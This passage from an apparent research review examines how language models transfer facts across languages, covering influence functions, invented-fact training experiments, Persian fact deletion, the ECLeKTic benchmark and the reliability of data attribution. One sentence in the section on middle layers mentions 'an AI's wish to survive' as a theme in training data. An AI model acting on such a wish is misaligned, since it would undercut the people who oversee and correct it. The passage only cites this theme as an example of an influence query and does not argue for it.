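In *How do languages influence each other?*, Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2023) studied a setting more favorable to cross-lingual influence. They fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual model, to classify text in five languages, with 2,000 training examples from each. The tasks were to decide whether two sentences were paraphrases, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether a product review was positive. For each test example, they ranked all 10,000 training examples with TracIn, a method that compares gradients at several points during training and adds up the results, without correcting for curvature.

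The 100 most influential examples generally included more in the test language than the 20 or so expected if language made no difference, but a large share still came from the other four languages. On the paraphrase task, more than half came from those languages even when the researchers doubled the amount of data in the test language, except when that language was Korean. Removing the top examples and retraining the model made it less confident in its correct answers, so the rankings reflected a real effect.

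Some of the influence across languages may still come from shared words. On the paraphrase task, an average of about 13 percent of the most influential examples were Korean, but only about 11 percent of those Korean examples were entirely in Korean script. The rest also contained other text, such as names in Latin letters, which could have matched the same names in other languages.

Choenni and colleagues also retrained the model without any Korean examples. It still answered 74 percent of the Korean paraphrase questions correctly, but only 4 percent of the previously influential examples from other languages were influential again. When a model has sources in the language of the question, the foreign passages that influence it may therefore be a poor guide to those it would use without such sources. This matters for facts that appear in only one language.

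These tasks are much easier to share across languages than facts are. The model only has to choose a label, such as "paraphrase" or "not a paraphrase", and the labels are the same in every language, but a model that answers the water query in Korean has to produce the Korean words for hydrogen and oxygen. Choenni and colleagues suspect that models share less across languages when they generate text. They tested only 125 examples per task and only one size of model, so their results don't show how model size affects this sharing.

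### Copying first, translating later

Connections between languages also develop during training. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on text in nine languages, half of it English, and saved 200 versions of the model along the way. They did not deliberately add parallel translations, but the text contained some, from 0.24 percent of sentences for Chinese and Indonesian to 1.61 percent for English and Spanish.

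Each version of the model was given five example translations and asked to translate another word. At first, the model mostly copied. After 9.5 billion tokens of training, it could repeat a word correctly 94 percent of the time, but it often repeated words that it should have translated. It also made mistakes by copying part of a word. When asked to translate the German "irrtümlich" ("mistaken") into French, it produced "irréparable" instead of "erroné".

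The model first correctly translated words that share no tokens with their translations after around 11 billion tokens of training. From then on, it wrongly copied the original word less often. By the end, after about 37 billion tokens, it translated 32.1 percent of the words correctly, including about 90 percent of those whose translation was identical to the original word.

To find out when the connections formed, Körner and colleagues combined the bottom and top layers of the finished model with the middle layers of an earlier version. With middle layers saved after 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through training, this hybrid reached 90 percent of the finished model's performance. The middle layers had learned most of what was needed well before the complete model could use it.

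This progression from shared tokens to translation resembles the one that Grosse and colleagues found between small and large models, but here the model's size stays the same. EuroLLM, which also has 1.7 billion parameters, scored 61.1 percent on the same test after training on 4 trillion tokens, about a hundred times as many. The two models differ in other ways, but more training can apparently build many of the connections that one might attribute to size. The failure of an 810-million-parameter model in 2023 does not establish a minimum size for cross-lingual influence.

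Körner and colleagues counted how often each word and its translation occurred in the training data, and how often the two occurred within 150 characters of each other. Together, these counts explained only 8.7 percent of the variation in when the model first translated a word correctly. The researchers also used a data attribution method, mainly to find the layers that promote or suppress copying, but they caution that it does not show what would happen if the training data changed. The study therefore shows how a model learns to connect words in different languages, but it doesn't trace a fact to a foreign-language passage.

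### Features that languages share

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for these connections inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. They trained a second network, with 30 million units called features, to imitate the model's MLP layers. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognizable concept, such as smallness.

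The researchers had the model give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They identified 27 features that seemed to work in several languages, 20 of which were active for all three prompts. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and the model responded with a synonym in the language of the question. The replacement had to be about six times as strong as normal, but it shows that the model uses these shared features to produce its answers.

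To compare models, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each pair of translations, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either. If two paragraphs activate 100 features each and share 40, the result is 40 out of 160, or 25 percent. They used pairs of unrelated paragraphs as a baseline.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. The difference was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, which have different writing systems. This is the best support for the trend reported in 2023, because it uses a different method and many more texts. But it compares only two models, and part of the overlap could come from features that respond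 to a paragraph's topic rather than to any particular fact in it.

Anthropic suggests that Claude can learn something in one language and apply it in another. The study makes this plausible but doesn't test it, because features show how a model processes a text, not where it learned the answer.

In Haiku, the shared features have stronger direct connections to English words than to words in other languages, so English works as a kind of default output. Körner and colleagues likewise found that their model was better at translating into English than out of it. The influence of foreign text on English answers, which the 2023 test left out, could therefore be stronger than the reverse, but neither study measured it.

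Models can also develop features shared across languages without a dominant training language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. Its middle layers represented the languages together, while its early and late layers were more language-specific.

### How a second language changes the first

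Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, measured an effect of foreign-language text on models' English, though not on their answers in English. They trained 40 models with 310 million parameters each, some on English alone and others on English and one of eight other languages, such as Chinese, Persian or German.

Because two separately trained models store the same concepts in different coordinates, the researchers used 3,000 common English words to line up each pair of models. They then checked where 1,000 other English concepts fell on 50 scales, such as white to red. A wedding dress, for example, might be closer to red in a model that had also learned another language.

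The bilingual models differed more from the English-only models than the English-only models differed from each other. This held in all 32 comparisons (eight languages under four sets of conditions), although some estimates for individual languages were quite uncertain. The difference was largest in the middle layers. The same concept could move in opposite directions depending on the second language.

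These models are less than half the size of the one in which Grosse and colleagues found almost no cross-lingual influence. The two results are compatible, because Mukherjee and colleagues measured the combined effect of about 50 million tokens of foreign text, while an influence score estimates the effect of one passage. The effect of a single passage can be too small to notice even if millions of passages together change the model.

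It is less clear that the second language contributes any knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that it might simply compete with English for capacity in a small model. Their comparisons matched either the amount of English or the total amount of training, but could not match both, because half of the bilingual models' training was in the other language. Replacing that half with computer code would help show whether the effect depends on a second human language. The study also covers only one model size and doesn't test whether the changes affect what the models write.

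In all of this research on models' internals, the middle layers show the most sharing between languages, or the largest effect of a second language. In the 2023 layer scores, role-play also drew mostly on those layers, but simple facts drew on the upper ones, where processing is more language-specific. A theme such as an AI's wish to survive should therefore cross between languages more easily than a fact whose answer is a particular word. This would fit the very limited transfer of facts from English to Persian that Oji and colleagues found under their strictest conditions.

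## Whether a fact learned in one language can be recalled in another

A model that completes the water query correctly in both English and Korean may have transferred the fact between languages, learned it separately in each, or guessed. The Korean and Turkish test from 2023 can't be used to distinguish these cases because it measured changes in probability rather than recall.

To separate these cases, researchers have to control which facts a model sees in which language. Two groups published such experiments in September 2026, and both found little transfer between languages. One group invented facts and added them to the training text a set number of times in each language. The other deleted real facts from the training text in one language.

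### Two thousand invented facts

For *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) invented 2,048 facts, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". For each fact, they had a language model write 200 to 300 short texts per language, in styles such as news items, advertisements and forum replies. They spelled the invented names in each language's own script, so Cultramive looks completely different in English and Arabic texts.

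They then trained models from scratch on text that was half English and half Arabic or Russian, with the short texts mixed in. They divided the facts into 16 groups of 128, one for each combination of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in English and 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 in the other language. After training, the models answered five multiple-choice questions about each fact in each language. Models trained only on English could readily learn the facts, with accuracy rising from 34 percent for facts they had never seen to 96 percent for those they had seen most often.

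To measure transfer, Gaber and colleagues compare the value of seeing a fact in a foreign language with the value of seeing it in the language of the question, which they call a native exposure. They fit a linear regression to the accuracy on all the facts:

accuracy in A = α + β_A · N_A + β_B · N_B

Here A is the language of the question and B is the other language. N_A and N_B are the numbers of times the model saw the fact in each, and α is the accuracy the line predicts without any exposure. The slopes β_A and β_B give the accuracy gained per exposure. Their ratio is the cross-lingual equivalence score, CL_eq:

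CL_eq (from B to A) = 100 × β_B / β_A

A score of 100 percent means that reading a fact in the foreign language is as good as reading it in the language of the question. A score of 0 percent means that it doesn't help at all, which is complete compartmentalization. In the smaller English–Arabic model, 1,000 English exposures raised accuracy on the English questions by 49 percentage points, and 1,000 Arabic exposures raised it by 0.3 points. Dividing 0.3 by 49 gives a score of about 0.6 percent from Arabic to English. Averaging the two directions gives the overall score:

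| Languages | Parameters | CL_eq | Native exposures that 1,000 foreign ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9% | 9 |
| English and Russian | 360 million | 1.9% | 19 |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9% | 59 |

By this linear estimate, 1,000 Arabic texts would help the smaller model answer the English questions about Cultramive as much as nine English texts would. For the larger model, they would help as much as 59 English texts.

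These scores are noisy. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.9 percent score runs from −5.5 to 7.4 percent, so the true value could be zero or several percent. The interval covers only variation between facts, because the researchers trained one model for each setting. But a second set of invented facts, about people with common names, gave a similar score of 1.3 percent.

The smaller English–Arabic model predicted ordinary English text slightly better than a model trained on only the English half of the data. So the Arabic text helped with English in general, even though it contributed almost nothing to recalling particular facts.

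### Two copies of English

Any of the differences between Arabic and English, such as grammar, vocabulary or script, could stop a model from recalling in one language a fact it learned in the other. Gaber and colleagues suspected that tokenization was the cause. A tokenizer turns text into a sequence of numbers, each standing for one token in the model's vocabulary. The Korean word 수소 and the English word "hydrogen" have different numbers, and nothing in the numbers indicates that the words mean the same thing.

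To isolate the effect of tokens, the researchers trained models on two "languages" that were both English. The vocabulary had 65,536 tokens, and for the second copy of English they added 65,536 to each token's number, so token 500 in the first copy became 66,036 in the second. The two copies have identical grammar, spelling and meaning, but the model has to learn that 500 and 66,036 are the same word.

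Facts learned in one copy of the language could not be recalled in the other. The CL_eq score was −2.6 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. When both copies contained the same text apart from the invented facts, the score was −0.1 percent. Separate tokens are therefore enough to prevent facts from transferring between two languages, even if the languages are otherwise identical.

The model's embeddings help explain the failure. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a token, and the smaller model uses 960 numbers per token. The model learned very similar structures for the two copies of English, in that words with similar embeddings in one copy usually also had similar embeddings in the other. But a token's embedding was hardly any closer to its counterpart's than to a random token's. The evidence from models' internals therefore calls for caution, because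 two languages can have similar structures inside a model without sharing facts.

Next, the researchers tied part of each embedding, which forced a token and its counterpart to share some of their numbers:

- **20 percent tied:** CL_eq was 8.6 percent.
- **50 percent tied:** CL_eq jumped to 82.7 percent.
- **90 percent tied:** CL_eq was 95.8 percent.

Fully sharing a small number of common tokens also worked. When the two copies shared the most frequent 0.1 percent of tokens, about 65 of them, the score stayed near zero. When they shared the most frequent 0.5 percent, which make up 29 percent of running text, it rose to 43.1 percent. The frequency of the shared tokens matters as well as their number. Of two sets that each contained 8 percent of the vocabulary, the one that covered more of the text scored 66.9 percent and the other 51.7 percent.

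Two methods also connected the copies without any permanent sharing. The score reached 78.6 percent when each token started training with the same embedding as its counterpart, and 71.8 percent when the researchers randomly swapped words between the copies in 60 percent of the documents. But when they swapped English and Arabic words using a dictionary, none of the nine settings they tried scored above 2.2 percent. An additional training objective that pulled together the internal representations of matching English and Arabic passages reached only 2.5 percent. So a method that connects two copies of English may do almost nothing to connect two real languages.

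### Arabic in English words

Gaber and colleagues had more success by giving Arabic the same tokens as English. They replaced Arabic words with English translations but kept the Arabic word order and grammar. An Arabic sentence that means "The small boy used a dictionary" becomes "used the boy the small dictionary". When several Arabic words had the same translation, they added a number, as in "dog1", so that they could convert the text back to Arabic. For the few words missing from their dictionary, they spelled the Arabic in Latin letters.

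This raised CL_eq from 0.9 to 12.6 percent for English and Arabic, and from 1.9 to 23.3 percent for English and Russian. The gain for Arabic was 11.7 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7.5 to 16.1, so it is unlikely to be noise. It came even though the converted text was longer, which meant the model was trained on about 23 percent fewer Arabic documents within the same number of tokens.

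The shared tokens had to have the right meanings. When the researchers shuffled the dictionary so that each Arabic word became an unrelated English word, the score fell to 3.0 percent. Spelling all the Arabic in Latin letters gave −0.3 percent. Romanizing a Korean sentence about water would therefore probably not help much with the English query, because the model would still have to learn that "suso" means hydrogen.

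The researchers conclude that separate tokens determine whether facts are shared between languages, while differences between the languages reduce how much is shared. The experiments with two copies of English support the first part. But even after word-by-word translation, an exposure in one language was worth only about an eighth of a native exposure in the other. Something besides the tokens must therefore account for most of the gap between real languages, possibly grammar, dictionary errors, or the fact that words rarely have exact equivalents. Tying half of each embedding also had much less effect between real languages than between the two copies of English. The score was only 1.7 percent, and it did not approach 10 percent until the researchers tied 90 percent of each embedding.

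### Swapping words in the English text

A few months earlier, *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (Sedova, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) had reported better results from swapping words. Its method, LINK, replaces random words in English training text with dictionary translations. For example, "Combine the lamb with the onion mixture" becomes "Kombinieren der Lamm mit der Zwiebel mixture". The German is ungrammatical, but the swaps are only meant to put words from both languages in the same context.

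LINK is intended for languages with little training text. In the main experiments, 97.5 percent of the data was English and 2.5 percent was German, French, Chinese or Hindi. LINK altered 90 percent of the English text and replaced up to 70 percent of the words in it. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, the average score on a set of benchmarks in the second language rose from 43.5 to 44.5 percent for German, from 47.8 to 49.0 for Chinese and from 38.4 to 39.6 for Hindi. English scores fell, for example from 56.2 to 54.5 percent in the model that also learned German. Results were mixed for four languages that actually have little training text. In Amharic, the models trained without any English did best.

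These gains are compatible with the failure of word swapping between English and Arabic, because the two groups measured different things. Sedova and colleagues used general benchmarks, such as school science questions translated into German, and did not track where a model could have learned each answer. A model that had only become better at understanding German would answer more of these questions correctly, even if no facts had transferred from English.

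One of Sedova and colleagues' own experiments makes this explanation plausible. They swapped words everywhere except in the scientific part of the English text. The score on German science questions still rose from 38.1 to 40.5 percent, more than the 39.3 percent they got by swapping words only in that part. They interpret this as indirect transfer of scientific knowledge, but a general improvement in German would have the same effect. Telling the two apart would require adding invented facts to the English text and testing them in German.

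### Deleting facts from Persian text

When researchers invent facts, they know exactly which training texts contain them, but a fact in 1,000 short texts written for an experiment is not much like one that people have discussed for a century. Oji and colleagues used real facts instead. Their dataset, SIFT, contains 500 facts of 20 types, such as places of death and official languages. Of these, 386 are about subjects known around the world and 114 are about subjects from the Persian-speaking world.

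The researchers took a model of 572 million parameters trained on English text and code, and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They mixed in some of the original data so that the model would not forget its English. By training on different versions of the Persian text, they could see how many of the model's Persian answers depended on Persian sources.

To test whether the model could recall a fact, the researchers put five possible answers into Persian sentences and checked which one the model assigned the highest probability. They chose wrong answers close to the right one. For Albert Einstein's place of death, Princeton, one wrong answer was Berlin, so a model can't pick the right answer just by associating Einstein with a part of the world.

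Random guessing would give 20 percent, but the original English model, which had not been trained on Persian, scored 26.0 percent on the Persian test. The researchers treat this as the empirical floor. The table gives the percentage of correct Persian answers after each kind of training, and splits the facts by whether the same model got them right in English:

| Persian training text | All facts | Facts right in English | Facts wrong in English |
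|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Complete | 46.6 | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| Without sentences that name both the subject and the answer | 40.0 | 48.9 | 30.1 |
| Without any sentences that name the subject | 32.4 | 39.9 | 24.4 |
| Sentences that name the subject replaced with neutral ones | 28.0 | 35.6 | 19.7 |
| Random sentences removed, but none that name a subject or answer | 47.2 | 61.6 | 30.1 |

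Deleting only the sentences that name both Einstein and Princeton is not enough to remove the fact from the training text. Even when the model didn't know a fact in English, it answered correctly in Persian 30.1 percent of the time, probably because it could still piece the fact together from neighboring sentences. Deleting every sentence that names the subject lowered this to 24.4 percent, about the same as for the English model. Deleting a similar amount of text at random had no harmful effect, so the loss of text did not cause the drop.

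After the strictest deletion, the model got 39.9 percent of facts right in Persian if it got them right in English, and 24.4 percent if it got them wrong in English. This 15.5-point gap is evidence of some transfer, because the English model's gap was only 3.4 points. If the model guesses correctly 24.4 percent of the time, it would have to recall about a fifth of the facts to reach 39.9 percent. This estimate is rough because some of the correct English answers were also lucky guesses.

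Less carefully chosen wrong answers would have made transfer look considerably more common. When the researchers drew them at random from the answers to other questions of the same type, the score for facts known in English rose from 39.9 to 49.9 percent.

The strictest deletion also removes the Persian spelling of the subject's name, so the model may fail only because it doesn't recognize the name. To check this, the researchers added the neutral sentences, which contain the name but reveal nothing about the fact. Accuracy fell from 32.4 to 28.0 percent with these sentences, but when the researchers phrased the test as questions, accuracy was 2.9 points higher with them than without. These results conflict, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the failure comes from not recognizing names.

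### Famous facts cross more often

Transfer depended heavily on how often a subject appeared in English text. Subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions had transfer scores near the minimum. For those with between 100,000 and 10 million mentions, the model got 46 to 51 percent of the facts it knew in English right in Persian, although it had never seen the subjects in Persian. Training on the complete Persian text, which did mention the subjects, raised the score for those with 1 to 10 million English mentions from 51 percent under the strictest deletion to 82 percent.

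This also explains why facts about the Persian-speaking world rarely transferred from English. Their subjects had a median of 284 mentions in the English text, compared with 196,000 for the worldwide subjects. The model transferred 25.0 percent of the Persian-related facts it knew in English and 41.5 percent of the worldwide facts. But it knew only about 24 of the Persian-related facts in English, so the 25.0 percent represents about six correct answers, some of which were probably guesses.

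A transfer rate of one fact in five is compatible with the much lower 0.9 percent from the invented facts, because CL_eq measures the value of each exposure and a famous subject has a great many exposures. At 0.9 percent, 1,000 foreign exposures are worth 9 native ones, and 100,000 would be worth 900. This extrapolates well beyond the experiment's range, and most mentions of Einstein don't include where he died. But it shows how a model can transfer some famous facts even though it gains very little from each foreign text.

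A fact that appears in only one language is usually obscure, and obscure facts are the least likely to be recalled in another language. So in fact tracing, when a fact's only sources are in a foreign language, the model often can't recall it in the language of the query.

### Facts from a single Wikipedia

Outside researchers can't delete facts from a commercial model's training data, so Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, used facts that are probably missing from most languages. They took articles that exist in only one of 12 language versions of Wikipedia, wrote 384 questions about them and translated each question into the other 11 languages. One such article is about Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. A model should be able to name him when asked in German, but to name him when asked in Korean, it probably has to use what it learned from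 German text.

*ECLeKTic* reports two scores. Overall success is the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly both in the article's language and in the language of the test. The transfer score is the percentage of questions answered correctly in the article's language that the model also answers correctly in the other language. Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall success, at 41.6 percent, with a transfer score of 65.0 percent. Olmo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, had an overall success of 1.6 percent and a transfer score of 17.2 percent. Google Research's *ECLeKTic* page later added Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an overall success of 52.6 percent.

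These transfer scores are much higher than those in the controlled experiments, and part of the difference may come from facts that the models learned separately in both languages. A Korean fan site may mention Tobias Meister even though Korean Wikipedia has no article about him. Goldman and colleagues assume that such facts rarely appear in other languages, but they can't check the training data. The commercial models are also much larger and were trained on far more text, so they may really transfer more, and the benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

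Gemini 2.0 Flash could understand a text in one language and answer in another, but it often failed to recall the same information. Its overall success rate was 34.5 percent when it answered from memory and 94.3 percent when the prompt included the relevant text in its original language. The reversal curse likewise affects stored facts but not statements in the prompt.

Telling the model which language the information came from raised overall success to 41.4 percent, and also giving it the article's title raised success to 47.4 percent. The model had therefore stored at least some of the facts that it failed to recall from the question alone.

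Script makes a large difference here, as the token explanation predicts. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, analyzed the answers of five open models on ECLeKTic and a similar dataset. After they controlled for the model, the source language, and how well each model reads the language of the question, a shared script raised the chance of a correct answer by 12 to 13 percentage points, but a shared language family added nothing measurable. The amount of text in the second language may matter less. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps* reports GPT-5's transfer scores (2025) as 45.8 percent between languages with a lot of text and 45.3 percent from those languages to ones with less.

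Names seem to cause part of the gap between same-script and different-script questions. When Bandarkar and colleagues gave the models the most important name in each question in its original spelling, the gap for the largest model narrowed from 6.8 to 4.1 percentage points. So the model sometimes knew the fact but didn't recognize the name in another script. But most of the gap remained, and some of it may come from translated names that are ambiguous even to people.

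The newest results, from June 2026, cover 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual transfer score partly measures how reliably a model knows a fact in the original language. If a model answers a question correctly in 3 out of 10 attempts in either language, its transfer score on that question is only 30 percent, even though it performs equally well in both. The score would rise if the model became more reliable in both languages.

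To correct for this, they ask every question ten times in each language and fit a line that predicts the success rate in the other languages from the rate in the original one. The line's slope is their Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score, and 100 percent means equal performance. On ECLeKTic, the average score was 79.1 percent between languages with the same script and 61.7 percent between languages with different scripts. Script made almost no difference in mathematics, where the scores were 89.6 and 89.1 percent. This fits the idea that the obstacle is recalling a particular fact, since a model can use the same method of calculation in any script. Newer models had nearly closed the language gap on the mathematics benchmark, but Bajpai and colleagues found no comparable progress on ECLeKTic.

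### What changes with model size

CL_eq was 0.9 percent for the model with 360 million parameters and 5.9 percent for the one with 7 billion. This suggests that larger models transfer more, but the difference in training may also explain the gap. The larger model was trained on about 140 billion tokens, some 19 times the smaller model's 7.2 billion. Körner and colleagues' model began to translate words with no shared tokens only after about 11 billion tokens, so the smaller model may have had too little training to connect the languages, regardless of its size.

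The straight line used to calculate CL_eq causes another problem. Accuracy actually rises quickly over the first few hundred exposures and then levels off. If a larger model learns a fact completely from 100 native exposures, it gains nothing from the next 900. This flattens the slope for native exposures and can raise CL_eq even when no more facts cross. Gaber and colleagues therefore also tried a curve:

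accuracy in A = a · log(N_A + c · N_B + 1) + b

Here c is the number of native exposures that one foreign exposure is worth, while a and b set the height and position of the curve. The curve fits the results better than the line, especially for the larger model. Its estimate of c does not increase with model size, at 0.15 percent for the smaller model and 0.09 percent for the larger one. The researchers still prefer the line because different combinations of a, b and c can fit the curve almost equally well, which makes the estimate of c unreliable.

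Even a very small c can matter for a fact that a model has seen only in a foreign language. If c is 0.15 percent, 1,000 Arabic exposures are equivalent to 1.5 English ones. Because the curve is steepest at the start, those 1.5 exposures would provide log(2.5) / log(1,001), or about 13 percent, of the accuracy gained from 1,000 English exposures. For the larger model, the figure is about 9 percent. Both are well above the 0.9 percent that the straight line predicts for the smaller model, so that prediction may understate transfer for facts that have no native source.

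Size made no clear difference in the other settings that Gaber and colleagues tested at both scales. With two copies of English, CL_eq was −2.6 percent for the smaller model and −1.5 percent for the larger one, both effectively zero. With Arabic in English words, it was 12.6 and 12.5 percent. Oji and colleagues trained models of only one size, so their experiment can't show whether a larger model would transfer more facts into Persian.

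Sedova and colleagues tested LINK on models from 137 million to 2.7 billion parameters and report that its advantage grows with model size. But the largest improvements came at 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, not 2.7 billion. These improvements were measured by benchmark scores rather than by individual facts.

Goldman and colleagues compared seven released versions of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Overall success kept rising with size, but the transfer score rose quickly only up to 14 billion parameters. The largest model, with about five times as many parameters, had a transfer score only about 7 percentage points higher. The larger models mainly knew more facts in the original language, so they had more facts to transfer.

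Bajpai and colleagues found the same when they compared two versions of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. Outside the original language, the version with 120 billion parameters answered 25.4 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 18.0 percent for the version with 20 billion. Its transfer score was also higher, at 61 percent compared with 53.5 percent. But the HAT score was about 82 percent for both, so the larger model's advantage came from knowing more in the original language. In the Gemma 3 family, the HAT score rose with size, though much more slowly than accuracy.

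## Whether influence scores show which passages a model learned from

In the training experiments, few facts crossed between languages, and larger models gave no clear sign of doing better. The 2023 influence scores seem to point the other way. To get from those scores to the claim that larger models recall facts from foreign or reworded text, one has to accept three premises:

1. A passage's score predicts how the completion's probability would change if developers added the passage to the training data.
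2. The rise with model size that Grosse and colleagues observed holds for facts in general.
3. The passages that a finished model is most sensitive to are the ones that taught it the fact.

Retraining experiments support using influence scores to predict how training text affects a model, but mainly for grammar and for large groups of sentences. The evidence that cross-lingual influence rises with model size comes from a single tested fact. For well-known facts, such as the composition of water, a finished model's sensitivity to training passages is probably poor evidence of how it learned them.

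### Checks on the 2023 scores

With the necessary corrections, the influence formula estimates how the finished model would change if it were trained on one more passage while penalties kept it close to its current state. This change, called the proximal Bregman response function, is more local than the result of full retraining.

Researchers can approximate this quantity without the formula by running the penalized training, which is slow. Grosse and colleagues did this for small networks that classified images or predicted numbers, and for one language model with 810 million parameters. Their influence scores matched the results about as well as scores from a much slower iterative solver, and better than scores without a curvature correction.

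The language-model check used five queries, including the inflation and shutdown queries but not the water query or any translations. It covered only the 810-million-parameter model, the one in which English passages had almost no influence on Korean and Turkish queries, so it did not test any model in which cross-lingual influence appeared.

Grosse and colleagues adopted the local quantity because earlier studies had found that influence functions often disagree with the results of actually retraining a model. They say they did not examine how well this quantity captures the training effects that people ultimately want to understand, so even influence scores that matched it perfectly might not show those effects.

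The researchers also looked at six famous passages that models can recite. In every case, the training text with the highest influence score contained the exact passage. But verbatim quotations are the easiest kind of source to find, so this is weak evidence that influence scores can also identify paraphrased or translated sources.

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that influence functions perform relatively poorly across several tasks, and suggests that earlier successes came from particular case studies rather than accurate calculation. The paper covers a limited range of tasks and models, but the cross-lingual result is a case study of this kind, based on two queries.

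### Retraining without the high-scoring text

The best evidence that influence scores predict real effects comes from tests on grammar. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* set aside the sentences that contained the pattern, then trained a new model without the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences among the rest, about 2.5 percent of the corpus.

Removing the sentences with the highest influence scores for a pattern always lowered accuracy on that pattern more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences that shared the most words with the test lowered accuracy less than removing the high-influence ones. Accuracy fell by a median of 11.4 points on the pattern whose sentences were removed, but by only 0.3 on any other pattern.

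So the scores can find text that matters even when it doesn't contain the pattern. But the experiment removed tens of thousands of sentences at once, so it doesn't show that any one sentence's score is accurate. A fact may also depend on far fewer sentences than a rule of grammar does.

Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences that supported certain facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and sentences that contained certain grammatical patterns. For the facts and patterns that a model failed to learn without these sentences, they checked whether the sentences ranked near the top by influence.

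The models resembled GPT-2 and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers compared three approximations:

- **GradSim** compares gradients without any correction for curvature.
- **TrackStar**, the method that Chang and colleagues developed, estimates curvature from the gradients themselves.
- **K-FAC** is a simpler relative of the EK-FAC method used in 2023.

Each sentence's score was its influence on the true statement minus its influence on a false one, to cancel out influence unrelated to the pattern or fact.

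K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts. For statements such as "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the top ten sentences contained the right grammatical pattern. For facts, at most 35 percent of the top ten in one corpus, and at most 26 percent in Wikipedia, named both the subject and the answer. The 35 percent figure comes from only 52 facts.

The scores could still be right despite these low percentages, because a sentence that names only Warsaw might help the model learn the fact. The researchers would have had to retrain the model without the high-scoring sentences to find out, and they did not.

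Their deletions also show that it is often hard to say which passages taught a model a fact, even for researchers who control the entire corpus. The full Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts tested. When the researchers removed the sentences that named both the subject and the answer, along with many that named only one, the model lost 261 of these facts but still got the other 400 or so right. The filter may have missed sentences that used other names, and the model may have guessed some answers from related facts.

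### How far the methods agree

Methods that measure influence accurately should produce similar rankings. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods that draw on four kinds of information: gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, and shared words. They fine-tuned seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five datasets and applied every method to 1,000 documents from each dataset.

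Methods that used the same kind of information agreed somewhat, but there was little agreement between methods that used different kinds. Even among gradient methods, full rankings corrected for curvature were almost uncorrelated with uncorrected ones.

However, the researchers could often use one gradient method's scores to predict which of two documents another gradient method would rank higher. This test is generous because they fitted the prediction separately for each test example and counted the order as predictable even when one method reliably reversed the other's.

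Schoenegger and Roth's results show that a ranking can depend heavily on the method, and Grosse and colleagues used only one method in their cross-lingual test. The results can't show that the 2023 scores are wrong, because Schoenegger and Roth studied fine-tuning rather than pretraining and did not retrain any models to check which rankings were right.

High scores may also reflect the form of a text more than its content. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions from each of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as yes/no and four-option multiple choice. Gradients for different benchmarks with the same answer format had an average similarity of about 0.4 after a correction for noise, where 1 means the same direction, while gradients for the same questions in different formats had a similarity near zero.

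This pattern held in models from 1 to 13 billion parameters and from early pretraining onward. Kim and colleagues used no curvature correction, and they note that the influence of pretraining documents is a separate question. Their result still suggests another explanation for some cross-lingual influence. An English sentence and a Korean query might have similar gradients partly because both are short definitions. A control passage with the same form but a different fact would test this.

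### One fact about water

The evidence that cross-lingual influence on facts rises with model size comes entirely from the water query, and one example can't show how common the rise is. Even if only 1 in 20 facts showed it, a researcher who picked one fact at random would have a 5 percent chance of finding it. If 20 randomly chosen facts all showed the rise, the researcher could rule out, at the same 5 percent threshold, that it holds for fewer than about 86 percent of facts.

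Water is also an unusually favorable example. Its composition appears in science textbooks in many languages, and the words for hydrogen and oxygen have standard translations. Oji and colleagues found that facts about frequently mentioned subjects were the most likely to transfer from English to Persian. A rise for water is therefore weak evidence about a fact that appears on three Korean web pages.

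For rewording within English, there are more factual queries but a weaker trend with model size, because even the smallest model's highest-scoring passages often contained the relevant information.

### What the end of training leaves out

An influence score describes how the finished model would respond to a passage, so a passage can score low just because the model already knows the fact. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) call this the saturation problem. To avoid it, they invented facts about numbered entities, which no model could already know.

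The mathematics of the last step in a language model shows how strong saturation can be. The model gives every possible next token a raw score s and converts these scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, raising its raw score increases its log-probability at this rate:

∂ log p / ∂s = 1 − p

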